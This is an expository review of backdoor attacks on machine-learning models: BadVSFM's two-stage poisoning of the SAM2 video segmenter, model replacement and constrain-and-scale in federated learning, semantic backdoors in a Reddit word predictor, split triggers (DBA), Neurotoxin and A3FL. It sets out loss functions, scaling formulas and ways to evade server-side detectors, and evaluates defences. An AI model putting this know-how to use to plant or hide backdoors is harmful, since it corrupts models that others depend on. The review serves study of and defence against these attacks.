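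SAM2 is a segmentation model that follows whatever the user indicates with a prompt, which can be a click, a box around the object or a complete mask. An image encoder turns each frame into features, and a mask decoder combines them with the prompt. A memory of earlier frames helps the model follow the object through the video.

*Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* first tried BadNets on SAM2, placing a solid 40-by-40-pixel square in the corner of 5% of the training frames and pairing those frames with empty masks. On DAVIS, a benchmark of 150 short videos, the poisoned model returned an empty mask for 3.5% of triggered frames after a click, and for none after a box or a mask. The unattacked model already returned an empty mask 2.1% of the time after a click. Three other triggers did no better than 4.0%, so the poisoning had almost no effect.

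The researchers looked for the cause in the encoder's gradients, the directions in which a training step would change its weights. They computed the cosine of the angle between the gradients for each clean frame and its triggered version. With BadNets, the cosine averaged about 0.27 and was negative for only 4.8% of pairs. Training therefore pushed the encoder in broadly similar directions for both frames and did little to make it distinguish triggered frames from clean ones. The attention maps also stayed on the object and were almost the same with and without the trigger. The prompt adds to the problem by giving the decoder the object's location.

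The researchers overstate how similar these gradients are by calling them largely aligned. A cosine of 0.27 is an angle of about 74 degrees, which is closer to perpendicular than to parallel. The ablation below is stronger evidence that the encoder is the obstacle.

### BadVSFM: the encoder first, then the decoder

BadVSFM is a training-control attack. The attacker downloads a public model, fine-tunes it in two stages and publishes the altered weights.

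In stage 1 the attacker trains only the image encoder f, and keeps a clean copy f′ for reference. The loss is

λ · average of ‖f(x_trig) − f′(x_target)‖² + average of ‖f(x_clean) − f′(x_clean)‖²

Here x_target is a single image the attacker chose. The first term gives every triggered frame the features of that image, whatever the frame shows. The second keeps the features of clean frames unchanged.

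In stage 2, the attacker freezes the encoder and trains only the mask decoder. The decoder must produce the attacker's mask for triggered frames, whether the prompt is a click, a box or a mask, and keep its output close to a clean decoder's for clean frames.

With the square trigger and a click as the prompt, stage 2 alone gave an ASR of 3.9%, no better than BadNets. Stage 1 alone gave 94.4%, but the overlap between predicted and true masks on clean videos was only 0.389. Both stages together gave an ASR of 93.0% and an overlap of 0.556. The attack's success thus comes almost entirely from the encoder, and the second stage mainly restores performance on clean videos.

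A blended trigger, a faint square of random texture, gave the best result on DAVIS, again with 5% of the data poisoned. In the table, mIoU is the average overlap on clean videos, and J&F averages that overlap with a score for the mask's outline.

| Prompt | mIoU, unattacked | mIoU, BadVSFM | J&F, unattacked | J&F, BadVSFM | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.642 | 0.596 | 0.526 | 0.411 | 95.3% |
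| Box | 0.902 | 0.846 | 0.729 | 0.583 | 94.1% |
| Mask | 0.909 | 0.895 | 0.740 | 0.643 | 66.1% |

The researchers describe clean performance as largely preserved, but they compare BadVSFM mainly with the failed attacks, which lowered clean performance about as much. J&F fell by 0.10 to 0.15 compared with the unattacked model. mIoU fell much less, so most of the loss must be in the accuracy of the mask outlines. A user who compared the model's scores on DAVIS with a clean model's would probably notice the drop. J&F fell less on LVOS, a set of longer videos: by 0.04 with clicks, by 0.07 with boxes and not at all with masks.

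The ASR counts only frames whose mask is completely empty. The ASR is lower with a mask prompt because the prompt specifies exactly which pixels belong to the object in the first frame. Raising the poisoning rate to 15% increased the square trigger's ASR with mask prompts from 48.3% to 74.3%.

Erasing a mask is easier than redrawing it. When the target was a circle in the middle of the frame, the average overlap between the output and the circle was 42.0% with click prompts and 14.7% with mask prompts. BadVSFM therefore gives the attacker less control over a mask than TAT gives over a box.

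The trigger does not have to touch the object. It worked in the corners, in the centre and at random positions, with an ASR of at least 92.8% after a click. A leaf, a traffic cone or a baseball inserted digitally into the scene also worked, with ASRs of 91.3% to 93.7%. Every test frame contained the trigger, so the tests did not measure how soon SAM2 would find the object again after the trigger disappeared.

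*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports high success rates on SAM, the still-image model that SAM2 builds on. Its attacks distort masks, erase them or create new ones, using triggers that the attacker optimises on a surrogate model. A better trigger may therefore be an alternative to two-stage training, though nobody seems to have tested this on SAM2.

### Five defences against BadVSFM

The researchers used DAVIS to test five defences on SAM2 with the square trigger. One of them, PGBD, is a 2025 method that repairs a model by using prototypes to manipulate its activations. The table gives the strongest setting for fine-tuning and pruning.

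| Defence | Clean mIoU, click | ASR, click | ASR, box | ASR, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.556 | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10% of the data | 0.784 | 97.8% | 98.4% | 44.1% |
| Pruning 30 channels | 0.538 | 98.2% | 96.6% | 42.4% |
| Spectral signatures | 0.820 | 97.9% | 88.8% | 53.2% |
| STRIP | 0.834 | 97.9% | 92.2% | 53.0% |
| PGBD | 0.544 | 91.5% | 91.9% | 45.3% |

No defence lowered the ASR by more than six points, and several raised it. Oddly, after fine-tuning, spectral signatures or STRIP, the backdoored model scored far better on clean videos than the unattacked model, which reached only 0.642. The three results for PGBD with clicks are also identical to those for pruning five channels. These oddities make small differences in the table unreliable, but the backdoor clearly survived, since the ASR was near 90% or above in every test with clicks and boxes.

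The study gives no detection rates for spectral signatures or STRIP, only the model's performance after each defense. A victim who downloaded only the weights could not run spectral signatures.

Stage 1 of BadVSFM gives all triggered frames nearly the same features, even if one shows a street and another a kitchen. None of these defences targets this weakness. A defender could compare the encoder's outputs for unrelated frames and raise an alarm when the outputs match. A defender could also run the original public model alongside the downloaded one and look for frames where only the downloaded model returns an empty mask. An attacker could use several target images to evade the first check, but that would not defeat the second.

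### No backdoor defence made for trackers

There seems to be no published backdoor defence designed for visual object trackers or video segmentation. In 2023 Cheng listed such defences as future work and suggested two starting points. A trainer might recognise poisoned samples, because their loss falls faster than that of clean ones, and suppress their influence. Anomaly detection might also filter suspicious images before they reach the tracker. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* covers task-specific defences only for classification and object detection.

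Some defences protect trackers against adversarial examples. *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* (2024) adds a network that needs only 5 milliseconds per frame, and *Towards effective and efficient adversarial defense with diffusion models* (2025) describes a defence that runs at over 30 frames per second. Both are fast enough for live video, but there is no particular reason to expect either to stop a trigger the tracker learned in training.

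Object detectors are the models most similar to trackers that have defences of their own, though *BadDet+* (2026) counts only one method designed to repair them. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) presents TRACE, a method for detecting triggers. It reached an average AUROC of 0.897 (0.5 would be guessing) on 42 backdoored models, while STRIP and three other trigger-detection methods from image classification failed completely. TRACE works because an object detector's confidence in an object with a trigger hardly changes when the background does. The same test might expose a pattern that captures a tracker's box, as in TAT. It would suit FSBA less well, for the same reasons as STRIP.

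## Replacing the shared model in federated learning

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* how a single client can plant a backdoor in the shared model. The attacker takes over one or a few clients, for instance by infecting smartphones with malware. On those clients, the attacker controls the data, labels, learning rate and length of training, and can edit the weights before sending them. The attacker cannot influence the other clients or how the server combines the updates.

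In the attacks on point clouds and trackers, the backdoor only had to be present when training ended. A federated model continues to train on data from honest participants after the attacker's turn, often after its release, so the backdoor has to survive that training too.

### Why poisoned data from one client does little

The simplest attack follows BadNets. The malicious client mixes triggered samples with false labels into its data, trains as usual and sends the resulting model to the server. Averaging then dilutes the client's contribution, and the honest clients' next updates undo most of what is left.

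Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this attack as their baseline, and a single round of it failed to plant a backdoor. When they tried a BadNets-style pixel pattern with "bird" as the target class, the ASR stayed at 10%, the share of birds in the data. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) gave one of ten clients 1,000 mislabelled copies of the image they wanted the model to misclassify. This had no effect on the shared model, although they cite earlier work in which about 50 poisoned samples were enough when all the data was in one place.

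### Scaling up the update

Model replacement, the attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues propose, makes up for the averaging in advance. Suppose that the shared model is G and that the attacker has trained a backdoored version X. If the attacker sends the model L, and the honest clients' updates add up to H, the server computes

new model = G + (η/n) · [(L − G) + H]

The attacker wants the new model to be X. Solving for L gives

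L = G + (n/η) · (X − G) − H

The attacker doesn't know H. Near convergence, however, the honest updates mostly reflect the peculiarities of each client's data, so they point in different directions and roughly cancel. The attacker therefore leaves H out and sends

L = G + (n/η) · (X − G)

Suppose the model has a single parameter, n/η is 10, G is 2.0, X is 2.3, and the honest updates cancel. If the attacker sends 2.3, the update is 0.3, the server divides it by 10, and the shared value moves to 2.03. If the attacker instead sends 2.0 + 10 × 0.3 = 5.0, the update is 3.0, and the shared value moves to 2.3.

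The honest updates don't have to cancel exactly for the attack to work. Putting the attacker's L into the server's formula gives X + (η/n) · H, which is the backdoored model plus the step the honest clients would have taken anyway. If their updates add up to 0.4 in the example, the shared value becomes 2.34. This step weakens the attack only if it is large enough to overwrite the backdoor, which is more likely early in training, when all the clients are still learning the same basic patterns.

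Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) report in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* that the honest updates did not cancel in their experiments. They replaced the theoretical factor with one they tuned between 1 and the number of clients. They needed higher values when the clients' data were more alike, presumably because clients with similar data tend to update the model in the same direction.

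An attacker who doesn't know n and η can raise the factor a little at a time over several rounds, checking how well the backdoor works each time. The factor need not be exact. In the word-prediction tests of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, where n/η was 100, smaller factors still gave a high ASR, and larger ones did not ruin the model's ordinary accuracy. With a plain average of m clients, the factor is m, however many clients there are in total.

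*Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 100 clients, ten per round, and eight pixel patterns. The table gives the average ASR for one attacker who starts after the model has converged.

| Data set | One round, unscaled | One round, scaled by 100 | Every round for 200 rounds, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.35% | 98.94% | 97.18% |
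| Fashion-MNIST | 2.69% | 99.82% | 99.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.68% | 99.82% | 85.86% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.07% | 99.70% | 94.29% |

The scaled results for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are identical for all eight patterns, so one of the two rows is probably a copying error. The last column shows that plain poisoning can work if the attacker takes part in every round. Scaling matters when the server selects the attacker only once or rarely.

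### Semantic backdoors

The triggers in the earlier sections were all things an attacker adds or changes, such as a sticker, a ball or a bend in the shape. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mainly study semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a feature that unaltered inputs can already have. An image classifier might label all green cars as birds, or a phone keyboard might suggest a particular brand whenever someone types the start of a certain sentence. The attacker does nothing at test time, and ordinary users may set off the backdoor.

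In one example, an attacker wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. Using adversarial examples would require altering hundreds of billboards, whereas a semantic backdoor would make every car that uses the model misread the unaltered advertisement.

A common feature has drawbacks as a trigger. Honest clients may have correctly labelled green cars in their data, and training on these weakens the backdoor. A user may also notice that the model gets green cars wrong. The attacker can instead choose a feature that appears only when they arrange it, such as an unusual hat, but then someone has to wear the hat to activate the backdoor.

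### Green cars and restaurant tips

For the image experiments, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 clients and had the server select ten per round. They found three suitable features in the data: green cars (30 images), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of a striped wall (12). Only the attacker received these images, and the attacker's goal was to make the model classify such cars as birds. The attacker trained on all but three of the images for each feature, mixed with ordinary images.

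The word-prediction experiments used posts by 83,293 Reddit users, each treated as a client, with 100 clients per round. One of the ten backdoors made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". To train this backdoor, the attacker put the sentence at the end of many different text sequences and computed the loss only on the last word, so the model learned to predict that word in many contexts while little else changed.

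Both experiments used a scaling factor of 100. After one attacker took part in a single round, the ASR rose to almost 100%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. For comparison, the word predictor guessed the next word correctly only about one time in five on ordinary text. A client could also plant all ten sentences at once, with an ASR of at least 90% for each, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

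For each image feature, Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the ASR on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three held-out images. An ASR near 100% therefore shows that the model recognizes the feature in those three images, but the attack might succeed less often on a wider range of green cars.

They also measured the average ASR over 100 rounds when the attacker controlled a fixed share of the clients. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with 1% of the clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker with 20%. In word prediction, an attacker with 0.01% of the clients, or about eight people, achieved an average ASR of 50%. At that share, the server would select a compromised client only about once in 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed far more clients, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. Its introduction gives 400, which would be 0.5%, while its results section gives 2.5%, or about 2,000.

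### How quickly the backdoor fades

After the attack, the ASR gradually declines as honest clients keep training. One of the weakest word-prediction backdoors, which made the model complete "like driving" with "Jeep", still stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors with common trigger phrases fade faster, probably because honest clients use those phrases too. Those with rare phrases last longer because word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word, make up 94% of the model's weights, and a client updates only the embeddings of words that occur in its own data.

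On CIFAR-10 the ASR fell and then rose again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that the attacker's low learning rate leads to a backdoored model close to G, surrounded by models without the backdoor. Updates from honest participants move the shared model away from that point, but it has already shifted in the backdoor's direction and tends to settle at another point where the backdoor works. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar recovery on CIFAR-10, to nearly 70% after 100 rounds. On their other three data sets the ASR fell to around zero in the same time.

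The settings of the image experiment may also have helped the backdoor last. With η = 1 and n = 100, the server added only a hundredth of each update, so ten clients together moved the model a tenth as far as a plain average of their updates would have. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of federated backdoor attacks, found that such a low server learning rate makes a backdoor more durable.

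Timing also affects how long a backdoor lasts. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the Astoria backdoor in the first rounds of training, it soon faded, but backdoors planted after 1,000 rounds tended to last. Later attackers developed methods to make backdoors more durable.

Replacing the model a second time can erase the first backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues had eight attackers, each with a different trigger and target class, replace the model in turn, ten rounds apart. Each backdoor was almost gone by the time the next attacker replaced the model. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the repeated replacements reduced the final model's accuracy on clean images to 0.5%, the same as guessing.

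### Keeping the submitted model ordinary

A scaled update is much larger than an honest one, which could give the attacker away unless secure aggregation hides it. For servers that can inspect single updates, Bagdasaryan and colleagues add a term to the attacker's loss:

loss = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano

L_class measures errors on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor samples, so it keeps the model good at both tasks. L_ano measures how unusual the model is by the server's detection criterion, and α balances the two. For example, if the detector checks the angle between the submitted model and the shared one, L_ano can be one minus the cosine of that angle. The attacker trains with this loss and then scales up the result, a method called constrain-and-scale. The method assumes the attacker knows which detector the server uses.

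The penalty applies before the scaling, which multiplies the distance between X and G by the full factor. An attacker who wants to stay inconspicuous may therefore have to accept a smaller factor and a weaker backdoor. If the detector looks only at the size of the update, the attacker can train without the extra term and scale up to the largest size S that the server accepts:

factor = S / ‖X − G‖

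In the one-parameter example, suppose the server rejects any model more than 1.0 away from G. A single attacker can then send at most 3.0, which moves the shared value to 2.1. Three attackers who each send 3.0 move it to 2.3. In word prediction, five compromised clients out of 100 in a round reached an ASR of 50% with updates of normal size.

The choice of backdoor also affects the size of the update. With a scaling factor of 80, the update for "pasta from Astoria is delicious" had a norm of 53.3. Changing "is" to the rarer "tastes" halved this to 26.7, while changing "delicious" to the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5. A backdoor is therefore easiest to hide when an unusual opening is followed by a common word.

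Honest clients also differ a great deal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tracked 100 rounds of CIFAR-10 training in which the shared model was already about 91% accurate. Twenty-eight of the 100 clients at least once submitted a model with only 10% accuracy, because their data covered the classes so unevenly. A server that rejected every inaccurate model would have lost many honest contributions.

### Boosting only the malicious part

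Bhagoji and colleagues studied a related attack with a narrower aim, which is to make the shared model misclassify one particular image, such as by labeling a sandal as a sneaker. This is hardly a backdoor in the usual sense, because it has no trigger that works on other images.

In the main experiment, on Fashion-MNIST, ten clients took part in every round, and one of them was malicious. The attacker trained on the chosen image with the false label and multiplied the resulting update by ten. By the third round, the shared model assigned the false label to that image with 93% confidence, and it still became accurate on ordinary images.

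This update would be easy to detect, because the attacker's own model was much less accurate than the shared one. A second version therefore minimises

λ · L(chosen image) + L(own data) + ρ · ‖δ − δ̄‖

Here δ is the attacker's update and δ̄ is the average honest update from the previous round. The second term keeps the model accurate, the third keeps the update close to those of honest clients, and λ boosts only the malicious part. In 10 of 15 rounds, this version passed a check that rejected models more than 10 percentage points less accurate than the rest.

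A third version alternates between the two aims. The attacker takes a step towards the false label, boosts it, and then takes ten steps that improve accuracy and reduce the distance to the honest updates. This passed the accuracy check and gave distances in the same range as those between honest clients. The model learned the false label more slowly, with a confidence of 34% in the third round. That rose to 89% when the attacker estimated H, which model replacement leaves out, by assuming that the honest clients would repeat their last combined update, and corrected for it in advance.

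The two groups criticise each other's attacks. Bhagoji and colleagues call full replacement ineffective before the model has converged. The timing tests of Bagdasaryan and colleagues partly support this, since backdoors inserted early in training did not last. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that boosting only the malicious part makes the model forget quickly, so the attacker must take part in every round. The ten-client experiment did not test whether the backdoor would persist without the attacker, because the attacker stayed throughout.

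### Is single-shot replacement realistic?

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, consider replacement less realistic than poisoning over many rounds, arguing that it usually requires privileged access and precise control over the aggregation. This overstates what the attacker needs, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker controls only a client and can work with an approximate scaling factor. A more serious obstacle for the attacker is that it cannot choose the round in which its client takes part. In the Reddit experiment, a single compromised client would wait 833 rounds on average for the server to select it.

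Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) make the most detailed case that the threat is overstated, in *Back to the Drawing Board*. Some of them work at Google, which trains its Gboard phone keyboard with federated learning. Many studies assume that the attacker controls a quarter of the clients, which would mean 250 million phones for an app with a billion installations. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who only alters data, and at 0.01% for one who breaks into devices and edits their updates, as model replacement requires.

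Their argument is mostly about cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, or could rent or build a network of hacked phones. The attacker would then have to avoid malware detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Anyone with that much access could make more money by stealing bank logins. In small federations of banks or hospitals, contracts and professionally maintained software make an attack unlikely.

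However, a limit of 0.01% does not rule out the Reddit attack, which used about that share. A single-shot attack could work with a smaller share. Suppose the server selects 1,000 of a billion phones per round. An attacker with 1,000 phones, which would cost $25,000 at the price above, could expect one selection every 1,000 rounds. If the server takes a plain average, the attacker would also have to scale the update by 1,000, which would make it very conspicuous. The backdoor would also have to be in the version that users receive, because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, the model in use on a phone is not the one in training. If the backdoor fades within a few dozen rounds, the provider might never release a model that contains it.

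*Back to the Drawing Board* tests untargeted poisoning, which is meant to make the model worse on all inputs, rather than backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust, but with 0.01% of clients compromised, its accuracy on a set of handwritten characters fell from 83.4% to 73.4%. With simple defences, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even with 1% of clients compromised.

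The size of the update is also the weak point of model replacement. Dao and colleagues tested a single-shot attack with 10% of clients compromised. Under plain averaging, the ASR was 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% on handwritten characters, but norm clipping, which limits the size of each update, reduced it to 0% and 0.5%.

Poisoning over many rounds avoids the large update but needs more malicious clients. In a test by Dao and colleagues, the server picked clients at random for 300 rounds, and 10% of the clients poisoned their data without scaling their updates. On CIFAR-10, the ASR averaged 58.2% over the last 30 rounds and stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attack ended. But 10% is a hundred times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical for data poisoning. Wehbi and colleagues prefer this scenario because they consider it more realistic, but they test it with up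 to 30% of clients malicious.

The share of compromised clients can also be misleading, because only the clients that the server selects affect the model. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, note that some experiments force every attacker into every round while others select clients at random. In one of their tests with scaled updates, a single attacker who took part four times came within 6.1 percentage points of the ASR of four attackers. A small group of compromised clients may therefore be nearly as dangerous as a larger one if the server selects them often enough.

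Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, argue for assuming the worst case, as cryptographers do. Their attacker sees all the honest updates before sending anything and knows exactly how the server combines them. A defence that stops this attacker should also stop any weaker one. Their attacks broke 13 existing defences, each with at most four malicious clients out of 20 and some with only one. One client in 20 is 5%, or 500 times the 0.01% limit, so these results are little evidence of the risk to a keyboard app with a billion users. They are more relevant to a federation of 20 hospitals, where a single compromised member is 5% of the clients and takes part in every round.

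## Split triggers, rare inputs and lasting backdoors in federated learning

The single-round attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues depends on a very large update, and its backdoor fades as honest clients keep training. Later attackers have tried to use smaller updates and make the backdoor last. Some divide the attack among several clients, while others choose a trigger that honest clients rarely train on or weights that they rarely update.

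### One trigger in four pieces

*DBA* (distributed backdoor attack; Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) splits the trigger among malicious clients. On MNIST, the whole trigger is four white bars near the top left corner of the image, each one pixel high and four pixels wide. Four malicious clients each add a different bar to some of their images, label those images "2" and train on them. No client trains on all four bars together, but the attacker uses all four at test time.

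The image experiments had 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. In one version, the four attackers took part in every round. In the other, each attacker sent a single update, scaled up as in model replacement. On MNIST, they sent these updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. For comparison, a single attacker planted the whole trigger with one scaled update in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the ASR was still 89% for the split trigger, compared with 21% for the whole trigger.

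The attackers have to take turns because each scaled update is large enough to replace the shared model by itself. Four in the same round push the model much too far and ruin its accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the attackers wait too long between turns, the first piece may fade from the model before the last one arrives.

The method also works on data other than images. Xie and colleagues divided 1.8 million loan records by US state among 51 clients. Three attackers each changed two of six features to values slightly above the highest in the data, so that the model would predict the wrong loan status.

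### Four attackers against one

The main comparison in *DBA* changes both the trigger and the number of attackers, since four attackers use the split trigger and only one uses the whole trigger. Xie and colleagues matched the total number of trigger pixels, but the four attackers still sent four times as many poisoned updates.

The paper's own explanation of its FoolsGold results shows the effect of the extra attackers. FoolsGold is a server defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other. On MNIST, it gave each of the four attackers a weight of about 1, the same as the single attacker, so together the four had nearly four times the influence.

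Xie and colleagues also let the single attacker send four updates, each with a quarter of the usual share of poisoned samples. The split trigger did better on MNIST and the loan data, and the single attacker on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. When they instead gave the single attacker a quarter of the data each time, the split trigger lasted longer on all three image data sets. They consider the comparison not entirely fair because one client gets four turns.

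In November 2026, Lian and colleagues separated the two effects. They reviewed 19 studies of backdoors planted by cooperating clients and found none that compared a split trigger with the same attackers using the whole one. They then carried out 875 training runs, most of them with one of four arrangements:

- one attacker with the whole trigger
- four attackers who all have the whole trigger
- four attackers with one piece each, as in DBA
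- four attackers with two overlapping pieces each

The clients, their data and the order in which the server picked them were the same in all four. In the main runs, the server picked ten of 100 clients at random for 200 rounds, and the attackers did not scale their updates. Another 100 rounds followed without the attackers. Each cell in the table gives the ASR at the end of the attack and after those 100 rounds, averaged over five repeats.

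| Data set and network | One attacker | Four, whole trigger | Four, one piece each | Four, two pieces each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 86.7 / 81.6% | 99.3 / 97.5% | 100 / 100% | 100 / 100% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 41.5 / 18.4% | 92.0 / 67.3% | 36.0 / 29.0% | 78.8 / 64.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 63.9 / 62.3% | 97.8 / 96.1% | 99.4 / 98.2% | 99.9 / 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 29.9 / 19.0% | 94.4 / 79.3% | 40.6 / 25.3% | 94.3 / 79.6% |
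| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5 / 17.2% | 87.0 / 53.2% | 86.4 / 43.6% | 88.4 / 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3 / 23.7% | 81.1 / 60.8% | 75.4 / 44.3% | 82.4 / 58.8% |

Increasing the number of attackers from one to four raised the average attack success rate (ASR) in every row, by up to 65 points. Splitting the trigger among the same four attackers helped the attack a little on the fully connected networks but made the backdoor fade faster on CIFAR-10.

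The poor results for single pieces on the two small convolutional networks are partly due to the settings. The attackers trained for only two passes over their data per round because that was enough for the whole trigger to reach 90%. With six passes, the split trigger did slightly better than the whole one on both data sets.

Lian and colleagues also repeated the original test with scaled updates on CIFAR-10. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger's ASR was 8.5 points higher than a single attacker's with one update, so the advantage Xie and colleagues reported does exist. But four attackers using the whole trigger were 22.8 points ahead of the same single attacker. Most of DBA's durability in this setting therefore comes from sending four updates, and splitting the trigger reduced it.

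### What a model learns from the pieces

In an example from Xie and colleagues, the poisoned network classified a handwritten 4 correctly when the image contained any single one of the four bars, but as a 2 when it contained all four. This suggests that the network had learned the combination of bars.

The later experiments suggest a different explanation, which is that split training plants several partly working triggers that the attacker can then use together. In models trained on separate pieces, the most effective single piece typically reached 86% of the whole trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. In 19 of the 60 models trained on pieces, one piece alone had an ASR of at least 80%, and none of the models needed all the pieces. An attack might therefore succeed even if part of the pattern is covered. A defender who tests only the whole pattern could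 also miss a piece that still works. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers for tests of individual pieces and found none.

Giving each attacker two overlapping pieces of the trigger made the backdoor more durable. On CIFAR-10, it lasted about as well as one planted by four attackers with the whole trigger, even though each poisoned image contained half as many trigger pixels.

The position of the pieces also matters. After 100 honest rounds on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the split trigger was 9.6 points behind the whole one when the bars were close together, but 16.6 points ahead when there was one bar in each corner of the image. The corner layout also helped on VGG-11, on greyscale CIFAR-10 and, slightly, on German traffic signs.

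This contradicts Xie and colleagues, who found the attack did badly on all three of their image data sets when the pieces were in the corners. They suspected that convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods, could not connect such distant pieces, but the network doesn't need to connect them if each piece works alone. Xie and colleagues also used one scaled update per attacker, while Lian and colleagues used ordinary updates over 200 rounds in their corner tests, which gives the network more chances to learn each piece. Pieces in the corners still did badly on the small convolutional networks in the newer tests.

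The original paper also claimed that DBA is stealthier, but Lian and colleagues found that filters on the server accepted split and whole-trigger updates at similar rates. In the corner layout, the split trigger held up better when they used Neural Cleanse to find the trigger and then trained the model to ignore it. The ASR afterwards was 58.4% for the split trigger and 35.4% for the whole one. DBA still works, but splitting the trigger helps only in some layouts. Lian and colleagues ran the corner tests after they knew the main results, and five repeats per setting are too few to measure small differences precisely.

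### Inputs that honest clients rarely have

Some inputs, unlike green cars, are so rare that honest clients hardly ever train on them. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) builds the backdoor on these edge cases. For example, an attacker might collect digits in a handwriting style that almost nobody uses and give them all the same false label. Honest clients' updates would seldom correct the mistake, and an ordinary test set would seldom reveal it.

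They also argue that, in the general case, a model that is robust to backdoors must be robust to adversarial examples. Making models robust to adversarial examples is a major open problem, so a general guarantee against backdoors is at least as far off. A defence could still make particular attacks impractical, so the argument matters more for guarantees than for everyday security.

The loan experiment in *DBA* supports the idea that rarely used features make good triggers. When the attackers changed six features that a clean model hardly used, the ASR was still 85.72% after 20 further rounds, compared with 0% when they changed six important features. Honest clients keep adjusting how the model uses the important features and probably overwrite the backdoor in the process. On MNIST, a trigger in the middle of the image, where the digit is, also faded faster than one near the edge.

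A backdoor triggered only by rare inputs, such as one unusual kind of handwriting, affects few users, and the attacker has to find enough examples to train on. Adding a sticker to any image is easier, which may be why most later attacks still use an artificial pattern.

### Neurotoxin: avoiding the busiest weights

Neurotoxin, a 2022 attack, applies the same reasoning to the model's weights by putting the backdoor into those that honest training barely changes. If honest clients move one weight by 0.5 each round and another by 0.001, they may wipe out a malicious change of 0.1 to the first weight within a round, while the same change to the second would last much longer.

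In the version that Lian and colleagues built, the attacker compares the two most recent shared models to see how far each weight has moved. If u is that movement and g is the gradient from the attacker's own training, the attacker trains with

g′ⱼ = 0 if |uⱼ| is among the largest 5%, and g′ⱼ = gⱼ otherwise

The attacker thus leaves alone the 5% of weights that change most and trains the rest as usual. This needs no scaling or special trigger, so attackers can add it to other attacks.

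Two later tests by other groups found little benefit from Neurotoxin. Lian and colleagues compared their version of it with an ordinary single attacker. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the ASR fell from about 43% to 13% over 100 honest rounds with Neurotoxin, and from 51.5% to 17.2% without it. Both backdoors lost about two thirds of their initial ASR, and the Neurotoxin one started lower. Lian and colleagues caution that their version may perform worse than the carefully tuned original.

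In the second test, from *A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), five of the 100 clients were malicious and the server limited the size of updates. Neurotoxin's ASR dropped below 50% soon after the attack ended.

One possible reason is that weights honest clients barely change in one round may change more in later rounds. The attacker has to predict from past rounds which weights will change little, and a client that the server rarely selects will have old information. Because the attacker skips only 5% of the weights, honest updates can also interfere with many of the rest.

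### A3FL: preparing the trigger for later training

Most attackers choose a trigger and then train the model to respond to it. Zhang and colleagues also adjust the trigger to suit the model. Earlier attacks did this using the malicious client's local model, but a trigger that works on that model can fail once the server averages in the honest clients' updates. When Zhang and colleagues tested one such attack, F3BA, its attack success rate immediately reached 100% on the local model but stayed below 20% on the shared model for the first few rounds.

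An attacker cannot know what the honest clients will send next. A3FL therefore prepares for a hostile case, in which someone knows the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. The attacker keeps a copy G′ of the shared model G and searches for a trigger δ that works on both:

minimise over δ: the average of ℓ(x + δ, y\*; G) + λ · ℓ(x + δ, y\*; G′)

Here x + δ is an image with the trigger pasted on, y\* is the target class, ℓ is the classification error, and λ sets the weight given to the copy. After several steps that improve the trigger, the attacker trains G′ for one step to give the triggered images their true labels. The attacker alternates between these two stages, so the trigger has to work on a model being trained to resist it. The attacker then adds the trigger to 25% of the client's data, trains the local model and sends the update.

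The experiments used 100 clients, ten per round, and a 5-by-5-pixel square as the trigger. The attackers were active for 100 rounds, starting at round 1,900, so the server would select any one of them about ten times. With one malicious client and a limit on the size of updates, A3FL reached an ASR of 99.75% on CIFAR-10, while the best of four other attacks reached 13.9%. With five malicious clients, A3FL's ASR was still above 80% when training ended, 1,000 rounds after the attack.

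It is unclear how much the simulated resistance contributes to this. When Zhang and colleagues varied λ, including setting it to zero, which removes the copy from the search, the ASR under the same size limit changed by no more than about half a percentage point. Fitting the trigger to the current shared model may therefore account for most of the attack's success while it is under way. The copy could matter more for durability, which those figures do not measure.

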